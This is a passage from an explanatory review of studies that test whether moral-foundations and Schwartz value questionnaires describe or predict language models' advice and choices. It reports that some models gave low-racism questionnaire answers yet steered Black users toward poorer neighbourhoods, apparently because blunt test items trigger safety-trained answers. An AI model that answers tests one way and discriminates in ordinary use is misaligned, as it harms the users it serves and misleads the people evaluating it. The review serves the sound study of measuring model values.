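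These missing scores point to a problem with the comparison. The human map is based on differences between people with different views, while a model's map is based on ten answers to the same prompt. A model with perfectly firm priorities would give the same answer every time and get no score. Among the nine models with a score at a temperature of 0, the less consistent ones tended to look more human (the rank correlation between consistency and φ is −.75). Perfect consistency doesn't prove firm priorities either, since the two smaller Qwen models may have listed the statements in the order given, which the study's automatic checks would not catch.

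Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints. The correlation with the closest viewpoint had a median of .14 and never exceeded .33, but many models' value rankings on the PVQ-RR correlated above .8 with the human ranking. The choice of statements probably explains much of this difference. Models and people agree most clearly in ranking power last. However, only two of the 140 statements have power as their main value, while 56 have universalism. Two respondents can agree that universalism matters more than power and still put the 56 universalism statements in very different orders.

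The results also varied between Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Within each group, the researchers compared the distances between statements on the two maps. A single model could resemble people on one group of values and have a weak or negative correlation with them on another, which an overall score would hide. The figures for openness to change need care because they come almost entirely from 69 statements on the border with self-transcendence, 56 of which are the universalism statements. No statement has stimulation as its main value, and only one has hedonism. The study gives no separate results for the moral foundations, although its labels would allow them.

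A forced ranking also doesn't solve the problem of wording. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated only .10 at a temperature of 0. They used three runs per wording, and the model's sorts normally correlated .47 with one another. If the wording had made no difference, the averages should have correlated at about

3 × .47 / (1 + 2 × .47) = .73

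### Which list of values to use

Moral Foundations Theory is the better choice for studying how models judge people's conduct. Users often ask chatbots whether someone has done wrong, and rating the theory's vignettes is a similar task. A model doesn't need a family or career to rate them, and its ratings can be compared with a representative American baseline. The theory's main disadvantage is that its foundations leave out self-interest. A model that encouraged users to pursue power at other people's expense might still score in the ordinary range on every foundation.

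Schwartz's theory is more useful for studying how a model trades off competing values. It covers self-interest, and its value circle predicts which priorities should conflict, which makes uniform or random answers easier to notice. But its portraits require a chatbot to compare itself with a person. Researchers could avoid that comparison and still test Schwartz's values by asking the chatbot which of two pieces of advice is better.

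Both frameworks came from research on people and could miss what is distinctive about models. Neither has a value for admitting uncertainty or for following a user's instructions, for example. As Zheng and colleagues describe, Biedma and colleagues (2024) tried to build a list of values from words that models themselves had generated. Meyer and colleagues describe another method, in which models judge more than 100,000 words and researchers divide each judgment into three parts:

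judgment = what models agree on + the model's general bias + the model's own pattern

The last part is closest to a profile because it excludes both the common view and a tendency to give high or low answers.

Deriving values from models' outputs has its own problems. A model asked to name its values may repeat principles that its developer has published. The resulting list of values may also change with each generation of models, and it has no human baseline. Zheng and colleagues kept their statements fixed so that they could compare models with people. A possible compromise is to collect the values that appear in models' ordinary replies, write test items about them, and give the same items to people. Value Portrait does part of this, since people rated its chatbot replies. But it then sorts the replies into Schwartz's ten values and leaves out anything that doesn't fit.

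## Whether the scores predict what models do

A moral profile would be most useful if it predicted what a model will do in untested situations. A hospital might want to know, for example, whether a chatbot with a high authority score will tell a nurse to follow a doctor's order that looks wrong. General questionnaires predict particular acts only weakly even in people, so a weak link between a model's scores and its behavior wouldn't show that the tests work worse for models than for people.

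### How well values predict people's behaviour

*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* reviews earlier studies that used people's general moral values to explain particular kinds of behaviour. The significant correlations were at most .2 to .3, so moral values explained at best 4–9% of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation). Studies of Schwartz's values have also generally found weak to moderate effects. By that standard, the correlation of .38 between benevolence and cooperation in Schwartz's money game is fairly strong.

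The article's own studies found weaker links in three samples of Dutch people who reported their own behaviour. The last column shows how much of the variation in reported behaviour that moral values explained beyond age, gender and education.

| Behaviour | People | Values | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unpaid care for others | 2,320 | Care and fairness, from the MFQ | 0.1% |
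| Hygiene during the COVID-19 lockdown | 1,396 | Four of Oliver Scott Curry's values | 1.8% |
| Not visiting vulnerable people | 1,396 | Four of Curry's values | 1.3% |
| Social distancing | 1,396 | Four of Curry's values | 2.7% |
| Days on which they ate chicken | 2,379 | Care and fairness, from the MFQ | 0.0% |
| Eating meat substitutes | 2,379 | Care and fairness, from the MFQ | 0.5% |

More specific questions predicted behavior better. Adding people's views on the care and fair treatment of animals explained another 4.7% of the variation in eating meat substitutes, and the general score then no longer improved the prediction.

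According to the article, a value affects behaviour only if a person notices that it is at stake, judges what it requires, resolves to do it, and then does it. Circumstances can interfere at every step, and one value can support opposite acts. Out of concern for others, one driver might speed to get a sick mother to the hospital, while another with the same care score might keep to the limit to protect other road users.

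A chatbot that gives advice doesn't have to give up time or money to act on a judgment, so its scores might predict its advice better than people's scores predict their conduct.

### Two moral foundations tests in one conversation

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues ran an early test in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now old models, the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same conversation. They define a hypocrite as someone who endorses a value in general but doesn't apply it to actual cases. For example, a hypocrite might call unfairness extremely relevant to right and wrong but see nothing wrong with copying exam answers.

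The researchers treated each conversation as a separate respondent, which gave them 189 usable ones for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They then used the five MFQ scores to predict the vignette ratings for each foundation. In Clifford and colleagues' American sample, the MFQ explained 17–38% of the variation in people's ratings. It explained 1–6% for GPT-4 and 4–10% for Claude. Some of that is luck, because even unrelated predictors explain a little of the variation in a sample. On average they explain

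expected R² = number of predictors / (number of respondents − 1)

or about 3% for both models. Claude's purity score also helped to predict its ratings for every foundation, which looks more like general severity than a concern for purity.

Nunes and colleagues' method can't support their conclusion that both models were hypocrites. Repeated conversations with one model differ mostly by chance, so a model that rated fairness extremely relevant and cheating extremely wrong every time would show no link between the two ratings, despite being perfectly consistent. To find hypocrisy, researchers would have to check whether a model with a high fairness score rates cheating as only mildly wrong. Both tests collect ratings, so neither measures what a model does when someone needs help.

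### Questionnaire scores and advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models' MFQ scores with their advice, which is closer to ordinary use. They tested 17 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each model answered every MFQ item separately, in five runs. They also gave the models questionnaires on sexism and racism.

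To check reliability, they changed the prompts in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives the results for the MFQ.

| Change to the prompt | Average share of answers unchanged | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the item | 63% | 41–85% |
| Listing the answer options in reverse order | 58% | 40–72% |
| Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon | 88% | 61–97% |

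The models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 Americans when the wording changed. The effect of reversing the options is more troubling, because each number kept its meaning and only the order of the list changed. Randomness in the models' word choice explains only some of the changed answers, because the punctuation tests included the same randomness and only 12% of answers changed there.

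The correlations between tests matched what research on people predicts. Models that scored higher on racism also tended to score higher on sexism (.47). Models with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and those with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). With only 17 models, though, chance alone would produce correlations at least this strong, in either direction, between 6% and 14% of the time. A tendency to agree with test statements could also raise authority and benevolent sexism scores together, though it wouldn't explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism.

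To compare the scores with behaviour, the researchers had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas. The care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas came from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, and the researchers adapted the others from Reddit posts. In one authority dilemma, Julia's boss has deliberately not told her colleagues about an event, and she wonders whether to tell them. GPT-4o judged which action each piece of advice supported, and its judgments matched people's in 88% of the cases they checked. A model's score for a foundation is the share of that foundation's dilemmas in which the model's advice favoured it. One model couldn't follow the instructions, so the table covers 16.

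| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average advice score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | .56 | .44, .64 |
| Fairness | 43 | .65 | .59, .71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | .37 | .32, .46 |
| Authority | 60 | .28 | .23, .34 |
| Purity | 44 | .51 | .39, .57 |

For all five foundations, the correlation between MFQ scores and advice scores was negative or only weakly positive. A company would have had no good reason to expect more caring advice from the model with the highest care score.

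However, the models' advice scores varied too little for the MFQ to predict much. The most loyal model favoured loyalty in only about six more of the 43 loyalty dilemmas than the least loyal model did. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one care dilemma, a gentle dog has bitten a neighbour's child, and advice to put the dog down counts in favour of care. A model that cares about animals, which the MFQ's care items count as part of care, might well advise sparing the dog.

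Sixteen models are also too few to find a link as weak as the one in people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, researchers need roughly

n = 3 + (2.8 / arctanh r)²

models, where arctanh r is close to r for small correlations. This comes to 85 models for a correlation of .3 and 194 for .2. Jung and colleagues' results make a strong link between the MFQ and this kind of advice unlikely, but they can't rule out a human-sized one.

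Averaged across models, the advice favoured care and fairness more often than loyalty and authority, much as models judge violations of care and fairness most harshly in the vignettes. The exact shares depend on how the researchers chose and worded the dilemmas. A foundations test could describe a tendency that models share and still fail to show which model's advice favours loyalty most often.

The other two questionnaires did worse. When users asked where to live in an American city, the models recommended poorer neighbourhoods to Black users than to white ones. The models with the largest gap tended to have the least racist questionnaire scores. Within a family, larger models tended to appear less racist on the questionnaire but discriminate more in their recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items about race trigger behaviour learned in safety training, while an ordinary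 request does not. Larger models may also know more about which neighbourhoods are poor and who lives in them, which would let them discriminate more effectively.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

For Schwartz's values, researchers have mostly compared different kinds of answers from the same model. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), for example, compares the values that models state with the actions they choose. Jung and colleagues cite it among several studies in which models' self-descriptions did not match their behaviour.

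Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, carried out a much larger comparison. They tested 35 configurations, each a particular open model with fixed settings. Twenty were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models. The 5,144 situations came from four collections, including DailyDilemmas and Value Portrait, and each had two or five written responses. The models had four tasks:

- Rate each response separately, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
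- Choose between two responses, with each pair shown in both orders.
- Write a short answer without seeing the responses.
- Choose between that answer and the written responses.

A model's ratings, choices and own answers can diverge widely, as GLM-4.7-Flash's did in a divorce case. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. Its own answer recommended a divorce lawyer and talked about regaining control.

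To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers calculated

effect = share of pairs in which the model chose the response it had rated higher − 0.5

with tied ratings counting as half. They averaged the result over the four collections. Eighteen configurations, mostly base models, gave too few usable answers. Of the other 17, ten met all the team's criteria, which included enough usable answers in every collection and a consistent direction. Their median effect was .23, so they chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time. The best, Qwen3.6 27B, did so 86% of the time. The other seven also showed positive effects in all four collections but missed at least one criterion, so they aren't evidence that ratings fail to predict choices.

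The team also converted each model's answers into a profile of Schwartz's ten values and compared how the values ranked across tasks. The median rank correlation was .73 between ratings and choices, .43 between ratings and free answers, and .50 between choices and free answers. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because no configuration had enough usable value labels in all four collections.

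The .73 correlation is less impressive than it looks because both profiles come from the same written responses with the same value labels. A model that chooses the responses it rated highly will get similar profiles almost automatically. The free answers don't have this built-in similarity, but their correlations could still come from preferences that most models share, such as ranking power low. Testing whether a model's ratings match its own free answers better than another model's free answers would help check this.

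The models also filled in the PVQ-40, the only actual Schwartz questionnaire in the study. The table ranks the values by their average scores on each task, although not every model had usable answers for every task.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
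| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranks near the bottom on the PVQ-40 but in the top three everywhere else, and universalism falls from second place to ninth in the free answers. Within individual models, the median rank correlation between the PVQ-40 and free answers was only .04 across 14 configurations, so a model's top values on the questionnaire were practically no help in predicting which values its free answers expressed most.

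The situations explain part of this. Security ranked first in the free answers for two of the collections, one of which consists of dilemmas about AI risk. Conformity ranked first in everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in Value Portrait. A model asked about a dangerous AI system will tend to talk about safety whatever its priorities. Likewise, we would learn little about how much people value security in general from the advice they give to someone in danger.

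The strongest result is that models tended to prefer their own answers. The researchers presented each pair of responses in both orders because position alone affected the choices. Ministral 8B, for example, picked the first option about 66% of the time. Each comparison counted as +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The average was positive for all 17 configurations that met the criteria, with a median of .79. This preference doesn't show that the models have stable values. A model may prefer its own answer because the style is familiar or the answer is more detailed, and the researchers found the preference even in models whose value profiles had shifted between tasks.

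### Scoring the values in a text

A rating is already a number, but a scorer, usually another language model, has to decide which values a free-text answer expresses. Two scorers can disagree about the same answer because several labels may be defensible, as in Grace's dilemma about the false expenses.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the same free-form answers. Two start with a parser, a model that extracts value-related statements from an answer. ValueLlama then classifies whether each statement supports or opposes a value. DeBERTa, a text classifier, only detects whether a value is present. FULCRA scores all ten values directly from the full answer.

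The team also had three people label the values in each of 200 answers. Their raw agreement was 73.8%, but people who label at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators' kappa was .42, which is moderate.

The last column of the next table shows how well the scorers matched the majority of the annotators. It gives the chance that a value the annotators saw in an answer got a higher score than one they did not see, so .5 is no better than guessing.

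| Scorer | Answers in which it found any value | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and ValueLlama | 53.1% | .585 |
| Parser and DeBERTa | 96.3% | .784 |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | Not tested |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | Not tested |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | .893, on 91 of the answers |

The main results for free answers come from ValueLlama, which matched people worst, partly because it measures something slightly different. A text that criticises a grab for power mentions power but opposes it, so a model that scores support for a value should disagree with one that scores whether the value is present. But ValueLlama also detected no value at all in almost half of the answers, which this difference can't explain. The researchers read eight answers in which ValueLlama had detected nothing and DeBERTa had detected a strong value, and all eight explicitly expressed a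 value.

FULCRA's labels came closest to people's, but it has the opposite weakness. It found several values in nearly every answer and usually scored the top two almost equally, so it is a poor guide to which value matters most. ValueLlama and sentence-by-sentence DeBERTa agreed on the top value in only 31% of answers.

These errors weaken the conclusion that questionnaires don't predict free text. Random errors in scoring reduce a correlation, roughly according to

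observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the questionnaire's reliability were .8 and that of the text scores were .3, a true correlation of .5 would appear as .24. The median of .04 is lower than that, so random error alone probably doesn't hide a strong link. A scorer that systematically mistakes one value for another could hide more, because it changes the order of the values.

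*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found such systematic errors when models were asked to name the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. The 20 models that gave enough usable answers for the analysis named the expected value 68% of the time and included it in their top three 89% of the time.

In 51% of the errors, the models mistook a value for one of its neighbours on the value circle. This was about twice the share the researchers expected from the models' general label preferences. For many pairs of values, the models mistook one for the other more often than the reverse.

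| Expected value | Value the models named instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

For instance, a scoring model can label a demand for equal access to medicine as kindness to people in need. Errors like these add up over thousands of texts, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. The scoring models named values from the openness group 4.9 percentage points too often and values from the conservation group 3.0 points too rarely. The severity also varied by model. One Qwen model mislabelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of the universalism texts, so changing the scorer could alter a profile more than changing the model under test.

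In the free answers in *STONIC*, benevolence ranked first and universalism ninth, the pattern this confusion would produce. The companion study did not include ValueLlama, which may not make the same mistake, but people still need to check the gap between the two values.

The expected labels are uncertain. They came from ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers kept only texts on which the two models agreed. Two people then labelled each text, and they agreed on only 62% of texts. Individual people matched the expected label 78% of the time, and the best model 86%. That model may be better than people at recognising values, or it may just share the tendencies of the models that supplied the labels. The researchers also didn't define the ten labels, and clearer instructions might reduce confusion between neighbouring values.

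### Models that play a person with a given value

Values predict a model's answers about behaviour when the model plays a role. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, such as power. They then gave the models the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality, on subjects such as helping others and giving to charity.

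For each model, the researchers calculated how strongly every value correlated with every behaviour, then compared these correlations with those from studies of people. The two sets had an average correlation of .59. The average was .42 when the models saw no description of a value, only a PVQ-40 that someone with that value might have filled in. The models could therefore infer from questionnaire answers roughly how such a person would describe their own behaviour.

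This measure compares the pattern of the correlations, not their size, so the match would still be perfect if every correlation in the simulated population were three times as large as in people. That matters because the human correlations are usually weak, and a model playing a generous person may be far more consistently generous than any real person. The results also come from models playing characters, so they don't show whether a model's answers without a role predict its ordinary advice.

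### Is either framework the better predictor?

Schwartz's values have the more encouraging results so far, but this doesn't make them the better predictor. In *STONIC*, the calculation linking ratings to choices only checks whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. It doesn't use value labels, so the link isn't evidence for Schwartz's theory. If the researchers had labelled the same responses with moral foundations, the result would have been identical.

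The fairest comparison is between the two questionnaires. MFQ scores had at best a weak positive relation to the advice models gave, and PVQ-40 scores had almost no relation to their free answers. But Jung and colleagues tested whether the model with the highest care score also gives the most caring advice, while Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether the values a model ranks highest are also the most prominent in its answers. If every model put care above loyalty both on the questionnaire and in its advice, the questionnaire would predict that order within each model even if it didn't predict the differences between models. Each questionnaire might therefore do better on the other study's test.

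The studies also used different standards. Chetvergov and colleagues required consistent results in four collections and corrected for the number of tests, whereas Jung and colleagues judged the size of each correlation by common rules of thumb. Only three models, two from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, appeared in both studies.

In both frameworks, the tests closest to the behaviour predicted it best. A rating of a particular response predicted whether a model would choose it, while general portraits predicted very little. The Dutch results on meat substitutes show the same pattern in people. A company that wants to know how a chatbot will advise employees about misconduct would probably learn more from questions about misconduct at work than from either general questionnaire.

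A direct contest between the frameworks is possible, since both teams used DailyDilemmas. Researchers could give the same models the MFQ-2 and the PVQ-RR, and have people label the two actions in each dilemma with both a foundation and a Schwartz value. They could then estimate

P(model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (score for A's value − score for B's value)))

once with foundation scores and once with Schwartz scores. If b is zero, the questionnaire says nothing about the choices. The better framework would be the one that predicts choices more accurately in dilemmas the researchers had set aside. This would use thousands of choices from each model instead of a single average, and it would avoid the problem of scoring free text. It would also need a comparison with a simpler prediction, that every model chooses whatever most other models choose. A questionnaire that can't beat that prediction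 adds nothing to what we already know about models in general.
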